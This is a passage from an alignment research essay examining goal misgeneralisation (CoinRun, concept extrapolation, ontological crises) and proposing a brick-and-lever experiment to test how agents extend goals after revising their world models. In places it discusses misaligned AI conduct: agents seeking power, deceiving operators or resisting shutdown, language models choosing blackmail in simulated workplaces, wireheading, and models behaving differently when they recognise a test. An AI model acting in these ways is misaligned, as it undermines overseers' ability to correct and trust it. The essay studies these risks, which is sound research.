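In the pessimistic case, a stronger predictor may not use human concepts at all. Wentworth (2024) attributes this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* and works through its consequences. Suppose a faithful translation of a human concept into the system's internal language would be too long to fit inside the system. Then the system can't be given human values, and it can't reliably follow instructions either, because it has no accurate version of what the words mean. If its goals include keeping humans around, it will act on its own concept of "human" and may replace us with something that fits that concept and takes fewer resources to maintain. These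 problems get worse as the system becomes more powerful, because its concepts become stranger.

Wentworth gives this view a probability of about 10 to 20 per cent. His low estimate is unsurprising, since he co-authored the natural latents theorem, which gives conditions under which one model's concepts must be recoverable from another's.

Yudkowsky's reply to Wentworth is more moderate than the view attributed to him. He would not be surprised to find a distinct concept of electrons inside an AI system, because every good predictor has to predict electrons. He expects AI and human concepts to differ more when they are about possible actions, and more still when they depend on how the thinker works. "Easy to understand" is an example, since what is easy depends on who is trying. He thinks human values are largely of this last kind, so a system could share our concepts of physics without sharing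 our ethics. Another commenter objected that a system that predicts people well has to represent their values, because those values affect what they do, but saw little reason to expect the system to adopt them.

Yudkowsky also doubts that machine-learning methods can reliably point a system at the goal its builders intend, even if the system has a suitable concept, and Wentworth agrees. Scaling up may well give models more of the concepts they need, but the small experiments are mostly about which of the available goals training selects. The clerk experiment suggests that getting training to select the intended goal remains a problem even in models that can explain both goals well.

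### What a small result can tell us about a large model

The small CoinRun agent's failure is enough to refute the claim that a correct reward guarantees the intended goal, but it does not show that larger systems will fail in the same way. The agent hardly represented the coin at all, whereas a large model trained on pictures and text would easily recognise one.

Logical limits carry over best, because their proofs do not depend on the learner's size. At the fork with the swapped exits, a reward of 9 for going left fits the expert's behaviour just as well when the learner is a huge network. The random-matrix argument that large size solves this problem is about the number of states in the environment, not the size of the network. The logical limits, however, apply only where their assumptions hold. A language model has read a great deal about what people want, which the theorems about demonstrations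 do not take into account. It might therefore guess the right reward even though the demonstrations do not determine it.

A mechanism found in small agents is a reasonable hypothesis about large ones. The maze agents stopped learning about crosses once their preference for red was enough to get them to the goal. That explanation doesn't depend on mazes, so it could easily apply to a language model that learns to be honest after it has learned to please. Experiments would need to test this, and the results from the model with 4 billion parameters suggest that some effects appear only above a certain size.

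The numbers do not carry over. A two per cent share of unambiguous cases made a large difference in both CoinRun and the clerk experiment, but the share that ordinary training needed varied about tenfold between the small grid worlds of Abdel Sadek and colleagues. The dominant feature also varies. It was usually shape in Brown and Young's mazes, but seemed to be colour in a similar test by Langosco and colleagues, which also used a small network in a maze.

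Researchers need to retest repairs on each new system. The documents that worked well for Tice and colleagues did not meaningfully improve OpenAI's model on tests of realistic behaviour. The model size, the amount of training text and the later training all differed, so we can't tell which was responsible. Kutasov and colleagues, whose documents did help, applied their methods to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards and saw improvements. However, they say they have no systematic evidence about how the methods scale.

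## What have researchers claimed on the strength of these results?

Researchers have used these experiments to argue that a failure can happen, that a repair works, and that advanced agents will behave in a certain way. These claims need different kinds of evidence. One well-documented case is enough to show that a failure is possible. To show that a repair works in general, researchers have to test it on problems that don't happen to suit it. To predict how advanced agents will behave, they need a reason to think that whatever caused the small agent's behaviour will also be present in advanced ones.

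### A failure that can happen

In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues aimed only to show that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. They write that the existence of a plausible proxy is enough for this purpose. They state that their work "does not demonstrate or address" mesa-optimisation, a hypothesised process in which training produces a network that runs its own internal search for ways to achieve a goal.

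The failure is well established. Shah and colleagues repeated the CoinRun experiment and got the same result. They also trained an agent with the coin placed randomly in the last fifth of the level, and that agent could later handle a coin placed anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues compare the failure to inverse reinforcement learning and distinguish two sources of ambiguity. Some rewards lead to the same behaviour in every situation, while others would lead to different behaviour in situations the agent never encounters. The ambiguity in CoinRun is of the second kind, so more varied levels can remove it. CoinRun is therefore evidence about ambiguous goals that further experience would clarify, provided that somebody also supplies the right reward.

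In *Concept Extrapolation*, Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023) use CoinRun more broadly, as an example of "value splintering", their term for what happens to a goal when the features it relied on stop occurring together. Their main illustration is death, which people before the twentieth century could define as the heart stopping because everything else about dying came with it. A police AI with that definition would now arrest heart-transplant surgeons. Franklin and colleagues conclude that an aligned AI would need to be able to extend its concepts safely to new situations.

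CoinRun supports part of this, since it shows that an agent can extend a goal badly, but nobody had to redefine "coin" in that experiment. When medicine learned to restart hearts, people had to redefine "death", and Franklin and colleagues expect another revision if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains. Their argument that AI systems will need to handle such changes rests on historical examples like this one, and their paper contains no experiment of its own.

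### From a video game to advanced agents

Langosco and colleagues warn that a highly capable AI system with the wrong goal might seek power, deceive its operators or prevent them from shutting it down. They present this as a possibility and cite theoretical work for it, since their game experiments don't test it.

Later writers have relied on the experiment more heavily. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) describes studies like CoinRun as "the most direct empirical evidence for spontaneous goal emergence". It does so in a chapter arguing that sufficiently capable models can acquire goals of their own, which may survive further training and override instructions.

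"Spontaneous" is a misleading word for the CoinRun result, because the agent earned every training reward by going right. It is also doubtful that the agent had a single internal goal, since its actor's actions and its critic's value estimates pointed to different goals. The experiment did not test whether the habit of going right would survive further training, and including a few training levels with a misplaced coin made agents much less likely to acquire it.

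Pierucci and colleagues add two examples from Shah and colleagues, drawn from quite different systems. In one, an agent in a three-dimensional world was supposed to visit spheres in the right order and had a red expert to follow. It learned to follow the red figure, and kept doing so when the figure visited the spheres in the wrong order. In the other, the language model Gopher was given expressions to evaluate and asked needless questions when it already had every value. These examples make it harder to dismiss the failure as a quirk of one game, but they show only that it can occur, not how often it will or which goals a more capable system will pick up.

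*Institutional AI* proposes monitoring agents while they work and rewarding or penalising what they do. This proposal needs only the weaker claim that a correct reward does not guarantee the intended goal, which CoinRun supports. For the stronger claim, the paper cites better evidence than CoinRun. In simulated workplaces, leading language models chose blackmail and deception when these seemed useful. A model may behave differently when it recognises a test, but these tests were at least run on the kind of system the prediction is about.

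Pierucci and colleagues also mention a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking in current systems. They think this is probably because the systems aren't sophisticated enough yet. That may be right, but the lack of examples could also mean that the theory is wrong.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues use CoinRun to illustrate how training can produce the wrong goal. Their argument also depends on two premises that CoinRun doesn't test. The first is that self-preservation would help with almost any goal, so an agent with the wrong goal would have a reason to avoid being switched off. The second is that people could rely on a bargain with such an agent only while neither side was sure of winning a conflict. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that opinions differ on how likely a loss of control is, but they say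 that even an unlikely disaster deserves attention if it is severe enough.

In *Misalignments and RL Failure Modes in the Early Stage of Superintelligence*, a blog post for the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, Yang, Yan and Wang go further. They say that goal misgeneralisation often emerges when developers train large reasoning models by reinforcement learning, and cite the studies by Langosco and colleagues and by Shah and colleagues. Neither study can support "often". Langosco and colleagues designed their games to provoke the failure, so its rate in those games is little evidence of its rate in ordinary training.

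One commenter on the ACE result predicted the opposite. An AI good enough at science to improve itself would notice, on first seeing a coin in the middle of a level, that its past experience fitted two goals. It would give them roughly equal odds and then test them, perhaps by asking a person. On this view, any agent capable enough to be very dangerous could do this, so it would be unlikely to misgeneralise badly.

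This is a reasonable point about the CoinRun agent, which hardly represented the coin. But it depends on the agent having the goal of finding out what its designers meant. An agent whose goal is already to move right has no reason to investigate, however good it is at science. In the clerk experiment, one model could quote the charter and still hire the cheapest crew. So CoinRun doesn't establish the pessimistic prediction, though the optimistic one needs more support than greater intelligence alone.

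### Two repairs and how people describe them

De Blanc wrote that the aim of the corridor paper was "not to close the book on ontological crises, but rather to open it". Its closing pages list problems for others to solve, such as what to do when an agent's sensors change, when the two models use time steps of different lengths, or when the models are large and complicated in structure.

LessWrong's wiki entry on the subject credits de Blanc's translation method with "adapting the agent's utility functions and avoiding a crisis". This is fair if a crisis means that the agent has no defined goal, because the method gives every cell of the new corridor a value. It is too generous if avoiding a crisis also requires the agent to keep the goal its designers intended. De Blanc mentions a second possible answer for the corridor, one step short of the right-hand end, though only by "stretching plausibility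 a bit". The person with the lamp would have wanted the agent in that cell, but the method gives that cell a value of zero.

The same entry also warns that if a very capable AI re-evaluated its preferences in the way de Blanc describes, it could start to behave in very unfriendly ways, and people might not notice until something went wrong. This warning deserves more attention than it gets, because someone who reads only the sentence about avoiding a crisis would think the problem had a solution.

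Pärnpuu's use of the paper is closer to its stated aim. In the thesis, Pärnpuu credits de Blanc with being the first to define the problem and describes the discussion up to 2016 as superficial. Pärnpuu also suggests that so few people had worked on the problem because programmers could still adjust a system's model by hand, which was easier than building a system that could do it safely alone.

Armstrong and colleagues make more ambitious claims for the ACE agent. They call their result "an important step towards eventually solving the alignment problem". They conclude that success in one test environment is only a good start, but that the method should solve many other tests of goal misgeneralisation because it doesn't depend on a particular type of model. They also say it could scale to a full solution.

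The evidence supports calling ACE a good start. ACE clearly improved on the standard agent in CoinRun, where the new levels separated two goals that a person could easily tell apart. But a method that can run on any type of model isn't necessarily suitable for every type of problem, and related methods did worse when the new data separated the possibilities less neatly.

### Armstrong on toy models

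On 21 October 2023, a few weeks after the ACE paper, Armstrong posted *How toy models of ontology changes can be misleading* on LessWrong. The post contains the carbon-13 argument and describes simple toy models of ontology changes as "very unhelpful". This seems to conflict with Armstrong's position in the ACE paper, because CoinRun is also a simple toy.

The ACE experiment is compatible with the post's objection to formulas that decide how a goal should extend, because ACE produced two candidates and a person chose between them. The long-term plan is harder to reconcile with that objection, since a footnote in the ACE paper says that the agent will eventually make the choice itself. In a 2022 interview for AXRP, a podcast on AI risk, titled *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, Armstrong complained that people had misunderstood the approach as one that relies on human feedback.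 He said that asking a human was a stopgap for present systems and was "ultimately not going to work".

Armstrong's comments on replacing the human suggest a better reconciliation. An agent might score each possible extension of its goal on several criteria, including simplicity, whether the goal reverses for no reason, and how well it fits people's preferences about their own preferences. Designers could add further rules by hand. For example, Armstrong would rule out wireheading, in which an agent seizes control of whatever measures its success, if somebody could find a formula for it. He put the chance of finding one at 40 per cent. The agent would choose by itself, but according to standards that people had given it. The post similarly recommends working out how we want agents to handle these changes and coding that into them.

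In the interview, Armstrong said that choosing the right extension was less of a challenge than having it among the candidates at all. In his view, if an AI is hesitating between making videos of happy people and making people happy, most of the problem is already solved. CoinRun tests whether an agent can find the right candidate, because ACE had to come up with "reach the coin" as a possibility. With carbon-13, anybody can list the candidates, and all the difficulty is in choosing between them. So a toy model may help us study how an agent finds candidates, even if it can't show which one is right.

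The interview includes an example of what Armstrong's team learned from a toy problem. Suppose a program sorts pictures of two zeros, one above the other, from pictures of two ones. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each curve of each digit would work equally well for sorting, so the pictures contain hundreds of features. The next pictures the program receives determine which features are worth separating. If one shows a zero above a one, the program has to treat the top and bottom digits as separate features, but if it shows half of a zero joined to half of a one, the program has to divide the picture differently.

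The experimenters also influenced which candidates ACE could find, even though they gave it no reward in the new levels. ACE found two candidates in levels where the experimenters had moved the coin. If they had also moved the end wall, "go right" and "reach the wall" would have required different behavior too, and a person might have had three pictures to choose from.

There is one conflict that I don't think these distinctions remove.

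*Concept Extrapolation*, which Armstrong co-wrote, describes the task as "inferring the true underlying reward function from limited data". That description fits CoinRun, where programmers had written such a function. But in the interview Armstrong denied that human values have a true essence for us to reach, and said that a concept can have more than one successor. The everyday idea of temperature, for example, led both to the quantity that physicists define and to the scientific study of what feels hot or cold. A goal based on such a concept has no single true reward function to infer, so success in CoinRun gives little reason to expect success with that kind of goal.

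Armstrong also said in the interview that a method shouldn't control a powerful system merely because it worked on images, and that experiments on images should lead to a theory solid enough to trust. Armstrong already had a mathematical framework that could describe any change of ontology, but it was so general that one could easily build examples where extending a concept succeeds and others where it fails. The ACE paper doesn't supply such a theory, and since the algorithm is proprietary, outsiders can't work one out from the method. The published result doesn't show that ACE is an important step towards alignment, though it may turn out to be one.

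### Reward transfer and the missing citations

Researchers hardly mention the maze and ant experiments in this debate. A search of research preprints for "ontological crises" finds de Blanc's paper but nothing on reward transfer, and a listing of posts under LessWrong's tag for the subject includes nothing on it either. Searches like these can easily miss a citation, so someone may have connected reward transfer to ontological crises elsewhere.

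Perhaps few researchers have used these results to make claims about ontological crises. Fu and colleagues kept the states fixed and changed only the dynamics, so they had no particular reason to discuss a goal that loses its meaning. CoinRun came into the discussion through model splintering, which Armstrong treats as a continuum from a repainted car to a change of ontology. A moved wall could also go somewhere on that continuum. But anyone who wants to use the maze or ant experiments as evidence about ontological crises will probably have to make the case from scratch, including why a reward that still works after the dynamics change should still work after the states themselves change.

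## What experiment would be a better test?

A direct test of an ontological crisis would need an agent that revises its own model and then acts without anyone telling it what its goal now means. Researchers have not yet run such a test, but they have built or proposed most of its parts.

### Extending the corridor

Each of the extensions that de Blanc left for others removes something the corridor method relies on. An agent with a new sensor would have no shared signals to connect the two models, so it would first have to work out which new signals correspond to which old ones. Different time steps look easier to handle, because if one step in the old model lasts as long as two in the new one, the detour through the new model can take two steps before returning. A continuous model has infinitely many states, so φ could no longer be a table.

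The published maps also suggest a measurement for a larger test, which is how reliably an old cell returns to itself when translated into the new model and back. The probability is nearly 1 for each end cell and about 0.85 for each middle cell. These probabilities roughly measure how much of the old ontology survives, and calculating them doesn't require knowing the agent's goals. De Blanc also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values, which would give experimenters something to compare an agent's choices with.

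In all of these experiments, the experimenter still writes both models. Arbital sketches a toy problem in which the agent learns its own model. The goal concerns something far removed from the sensor data, such as the cause of the cause of what a camera shows, and a program searches the agent's model for it. Later versions add new information that changes the model, then use environments so complicated that the same learning program could divide them up in different ways.

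Arbital also distinguishes "utility rebinding" (finding the old cases in the new model) from edge cases, such as whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. An experimenter can mark rebinding right or wrong, but may have no answer key for the edge cases.

### Agents that build their own models

DreamerV3 is an obvious candidate for this test. As *When in Doubt, Think Slow* (2024) explains, this agent learns to compress each image into a latent state, which is a short code, and to predict how the code will change. It then trains its policy entirely on imagined sequences. A separate part of the network predicts reward from the code and a memory of earlier codes, so the agent's estimate of what is good is computed from concepts it has learned.

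In an online discussion of the maze agent that looks for cheese, a commenter asked whether the results would hold for DreamerV3. Another participant expected DreamerV3 to miss the cheese in some test mazes and would have been somewhat surprised by a success rate above 90 per cent. The commenter would have bet at even odds on a rate above 90 per cent. The experiment is worth doing, but moving the cheese would not change the agent's ontology, just as moving the coin did not.

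An agent with an explicit world model also won't necessarily change its behaviour when the model changes. In *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) trained agents in environments with two targets, worth 4 and 2. Once an agent had learned to head for the target worth 4, they cut that target's value to 1 and let the agent experience only the area around it. An agent that used its model well would now head for the other target from almost everywhere. PlaNet and DreamerV2, the predecessor of DreamerV3, adapted poorly.

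Part of the explanation came from comparing two much simpler agents that differed only in which state they re-evaluated at each step. The one that picked a state at random adapted, while the one that used its current state did not. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) reports that DreamerV2 could adapt too, once its store of past experience dropped old samples that were close to new ones. So a robot could come to believe in bricks but still act as if there were a crate, for reasons unrelated to its goal.

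Other systems revise their models more visibly. *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) describes a system built around the language model Claude Opus 4.8. The system writes its model of an unfamiliar game as a program containing objects, types, rules and a guess at the goal, and rewrites the program when a prediction fails. It can also detect a missing distinction. In a deterministic game, the same action on the same type of object in the same context should always have the same effect. If the effects differ, the program is treating different situations as one, so the system looks for a distinction that separates them.

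This raised the model's score from 1.5 to 78.4 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules and goals players must discover. Removing the part that tracks uncertain effects lowered the score by about 20 points. *OntoAct* (2026) describes another adaptive agent. It had the best average score in seven game worlds with altered mechanics, but combinations of changes remained difficult.

OPINE-World already does something close to the commenter's proposal about keeping labelled examples. It stores the raw images and rewards, and after a revision it redescribes the old images in its new vocabulary. The new reward program then has to reproduce every stored reward. But the game keeps giving rewards, so the system can always test its guesses about the goal. If the experimenter stopped the rewards just before the revision, the agent would have to extend its goal without new rewards to check against.

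### Looking for the goal inside the agent

Ideally, an experimenter could read the agent's goal directly from its internals before and after the revision. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a 3.5-million-parameter cheese-seeking network. The network seemed to have several goals, since it went to the cheese in some mazes but ignored it and went to the top right corner in others. The researchers could alter its route by changing internal signals that tracked the cheese.

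A later, preliminary study used a harder game and was less successful. Its agent had about 5 million parameters and played Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The researcher trained linear probes, which are simple models that predict a fact from a network's internal activity, to predict what the agent would gather, craft or approach next. The probes were accurate, but probes given only the agent's input did equally well, so the accuracy wasn't evidence that the agent stored a goal. The researcher also tried to use the probes to steer the agent towards a different goal, but this failed.

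Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained a copy of the agent for 50 million more steps, rewarding it for only one thing, such as killing cows, then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights made the original as good at the new task as the copy. Two transplants at once mostly produced an agent that pursued both goals. But the researcher thought the transplants were strengthening particular reflexes, and found no general place in the network where one could write in any goal. So for now, a test has to rely mainly on the agent's choices.

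### Checking that the model has changed

An experimenter also needs to know that the agent revised its model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) offers one way to check this from behaviour alone. It proves that the environment's probabilities can be recovered from the choices of agents that can achieve many different goals, including long sequences of steps.

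Suppose a push moves the crate 70 per cent of the time. We give the robot a choice of two goals. If its first step is north, it succeeds when at most k of its next 100 pushes move the crate, and if its first step is south, it succeeds when more than k do. A competent robot goes south when k is 50 and north when k is 90. It switches when k is about 70, which tells us the probability that a push moves the crate.

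If P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ the estimate, the theorem guarantees

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of stages in any goal the agent can handle, and δ is the largest fraction by which its success rate may fall below the best possible. With P at 0.7 and δ at 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 for goals of 100 stages and 0.02 for goals of 1,000. Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed some goals completely, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the recovered model was still accurate on average.

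The method has three limits. First, the experimenter has to supply the list of states, because the either-or goals mention them. An experimenter could ask about the crate and then about single bricks, and a robot that handled the brick questions well must have learned how bricks behave. But the experimenter couldn't use these questions to discover an ontology they hadn't thought of. Second, the theorem recovers the true dynamics, which the agent has learned if it is competent. To recover a mistaken model, the experimenter has to assume that the agent acts consistently on some model of its own. Third, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action need not have learned any dynamics.

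The original theorem assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions, but only for goals about the real states. If the goals are about observations, an agent can be optimal without knowing the world behind those observations. Questions for a robot with a camera should therefore be about bricks rather than pictures of bricks.

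Simpler tests can support this. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, let players explore 43 small grid worlds without reward and then scored them in modified versions. Players had to fill in hidden parts of a scene, plan a route to a target arrangement, or report when the world first stopped following its old rules. The last task would show when an agent notices that its model has failed. None of the tests depends on how the agent represents the world.

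### One design from these parts

The following design combines these parts but is not a published proposal. It uses a larger version of the crate room, whose rules never change. The crate is twenty loose bricks from the start, but they move together on the open floor. They can be separated only at a narrow gap on the far side, which is closed off at first.

1. The agent learns a model of the room from camera images and learns its goal from reward. It always sees a whole crate.
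2. The rewards stop and the gap opens. The agent explores, finds that "the crate" no longer predicts what it sees, and revises its model. It keeps its old images and the rewards that went with them.
3. The experimenter checks that the model now includes bricks.
4. The agent makes choices about piles it has never had reward for.

Half the agents train in a plain room, where they get reward when the crate is in the north-east corner. For the other half, the corner has a pressure plate that opens a door, and they get reward when a delivery arrives through the door. The two rules usually give the same reward, but in a tenth of the episodes the door jams with the crate in place, or somebody props it open without the crate, so the record shows that reward depends on the deliveries. While exploring, these agents can discover that any twelve bricks will hold the door open.

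A DreamerV3-type agent suits the design because its reward predictor is a separate part. However, if the agent's internal representation changes while no reward arrives, the predictor's inputs will no longer mean what they did, and its output may become noise. Retraining the predictor on the stored images should fix its output for the old cases, so the experiment should measure this risk by comparing agents with and without retraining.

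The first control group gets the brick model from the experimenter, as in the corridor experiment and, more or less, the *Flatland* one, but keeps its old policy and stored rewards. The second has a brick model from the start and trains with the same rewards on the same whole crates, so it never has to carry a goal from one model to another. Every group gets the same practice with loose bricks, so a difference between them should come from the change of model or from who made it.

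### Three kinds of question

The test offers the agent two levers, whose effects it has learned during exploration. One leaves twelve bricks in the corner and eight in the next square. The other is a gamble that produces either a complete pile in the corner or no bricks there at all. The agent chooses once when the chance of a complete pile is 50 per cent and once when it is 80 per cent. Its two answers distinguish the three rules from the original bricks example:

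| Rule | Against a 50% gamble | Against an 80% gamble |
|---|---|---|
| all twenty bricks must be there | gamble | gamble |
| most of them are enough | twelve bricks | twelve bricks |
| a twentieth for each brick | twelve bricks (0.6 against 0.5) | gamble (0.8 against 0.6) |

In the room with the door, the larger purpose determines the correct choice. Twelve bricks let the deliveries through, so the agent should choose twelve both times. The score is the share of agents that do this, and random choice would give 25 per cent.

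In the plain room, the same piles become an open question, so there is no success rate to report. The experimenter can instead report the share of agents that follow each rule, whether an agent gives the same answer when asked again, and how often two agents with the same training agree. A third lever, which asks a person, would show whether an agent notices that its training hasn't settled the matter. (Arbital points out that this safeguard can fail in the same way as the goal, if the revision also disturbs the agent's concept of the person to ask.)

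The open questions can also show whether agents choose a convenient interpretation. During exploration, half of each group could work with bricks that make a complete pile very hard to build. Using the levers requires no building, so the difficulty shouldn't affect the choices. If these agents still favour "most of them", the difficulty has influenced what they count as success.

Human judges disagree about the remaining questions. Suppose all the deliveries in training were prompt, but now a pile holds the door open and partly blocks the path, so that every delivery arrives late. Some judges will say that the owner still gets the goods, and others that the owner wanted them promptly. To sort the questions, the experimenter can show judges the training record and ask which outcome the owner would prefer and whether the record settles it. A question belongs in this group if most judges say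 that the record settles it but they disagree about the answer. The experimenter can then compare the judges' answers with the agents' choices. If 60 per cent of judges and 90 per cent of agents accept the late deliveries, the gap is 30 points. A large gap would show that the agents extend the goal in a way that many people would not, though a small one wouldn't mean that any agent was right.

### Measuring skill separately

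An agent may fail to build a pile because it lacks the goal or because it lacks the ability. In the *OntoAct* tests, a rival system kept waiting because it had learned conditions so restrictive that they blocked its planner. An observer could have mistaken this for a lost goal. An observer can also mistake chance for a goal. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* reports that even an agent moving at random usually reached one of the objects before time ran out, though it took 96 steps on average and a trained agent took 4. Reaching an object was therefore poor evidence that the agent had that goal, so the study plotted preferences against capabilities.

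The levers remove most of the need for skill. As a further check, the experimenter can copy each agent after the revision, reward the copy for producing a particular pile, and see how well it does. The test needs a copy because the extra reward would change the original's goal. Wan and colleagues don't judge the adaptivity of an agent that never mastered the original task, and the same rule makes sense here. An agent that can't predict what the levers do, or that still predicts a solid crate, should count as a failure of learning and not as evidence about goals.

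### What each side predicts

If Stuart Armstrong is right that an ontological crisis is just another failure of extrapolation, all three groups should behave alike. If the change of model adds a difficulty of its own, both revised groups should do worse than the group that had the brick model from the start. If the trouble comes from agents making the change themselves, only the self-revising group should do worse. The numbers below are invented to show these patterns. Each cell lists the self-revising group, the group given the brick model, and the group that had it from the start, in that order.

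| Measurement | Only extrapolation matters | Any change of model matters | Self-revision matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| prefers a complete pile in the corner to an empty corner (%) | 95 / 95 / 95 | 75 / 75 / 95 | 75 / 95 / 95 |
| right on questions that the purpose fixes (%) | 85 / 85 / 85 | 60 / 60 / 85 | 60 / 85 / 85 |
| shift towards the easier rule on open questions (points) | 5 / 5 / 5 | 25 / 25 / 5 | 25 / 5 / 5 |
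| gap from the judges' split on disputed questions (points) | 15 / 15 / 15 | 30 / 30 / 15 | 30 / 15 / 15 |

With fifty agents in each group, the difference between 60 and 85 per cent would be about three standard errors, so it would be unlikely to arise by chance. With only five in each group, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

Comparing the two rooms would test Armstrong's carbon-13 argument. If a bare goal doesn't settle which rule to follow, agents in the plain room might divide 40, 35 and 25 per cent between the three rules (also invented figures), and two agents picked at random would agree only about a third of the time. If one way of extending "crate in the corner" is much more natural than the others, perhaps 85 per cent would follow the same rule even without a door. Agents of one design may share a bias that other designs lack, so that result would be more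 convincing if quite different learners converged on the same rule.

### Objections that would remain

The experimenter still builds the room and knows about the bricks in advance. This makes scoring possible, but in the case that worries people, nobody has the new ontology yet. The bricks are also a mild surprise because they occupy the same squares as the crate did, so the change is closer to ceasing to believe in gods than to discovering quantum physics.

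The door helps only because deliveries mean the same thing before and after the revision, so the design can't show what an agent does when its larger purpose breaks down as well. An experimenter could give the deliveries a further purpose and then break that, but some purpose has to stay intact to provide the answers.

The agent's size is also a problem, because a small agent might show no effect where a large one would, as happened with the 4-billion-parameter model in the clerk experiment. An agent like OPINE-World would make the revision easier to follow, but its language model was trained on text about crates, bricks and deliveries and could just predict what people would say. Using unfamiliar objects would reduce this problem but not remove it. A capable agent might also recognise the levers as a test and choose whatever it expected the experimenter to approve of.

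Even a perfect run of the experiment would show only how agents behave, so questions about how they ought to behave would remain open.
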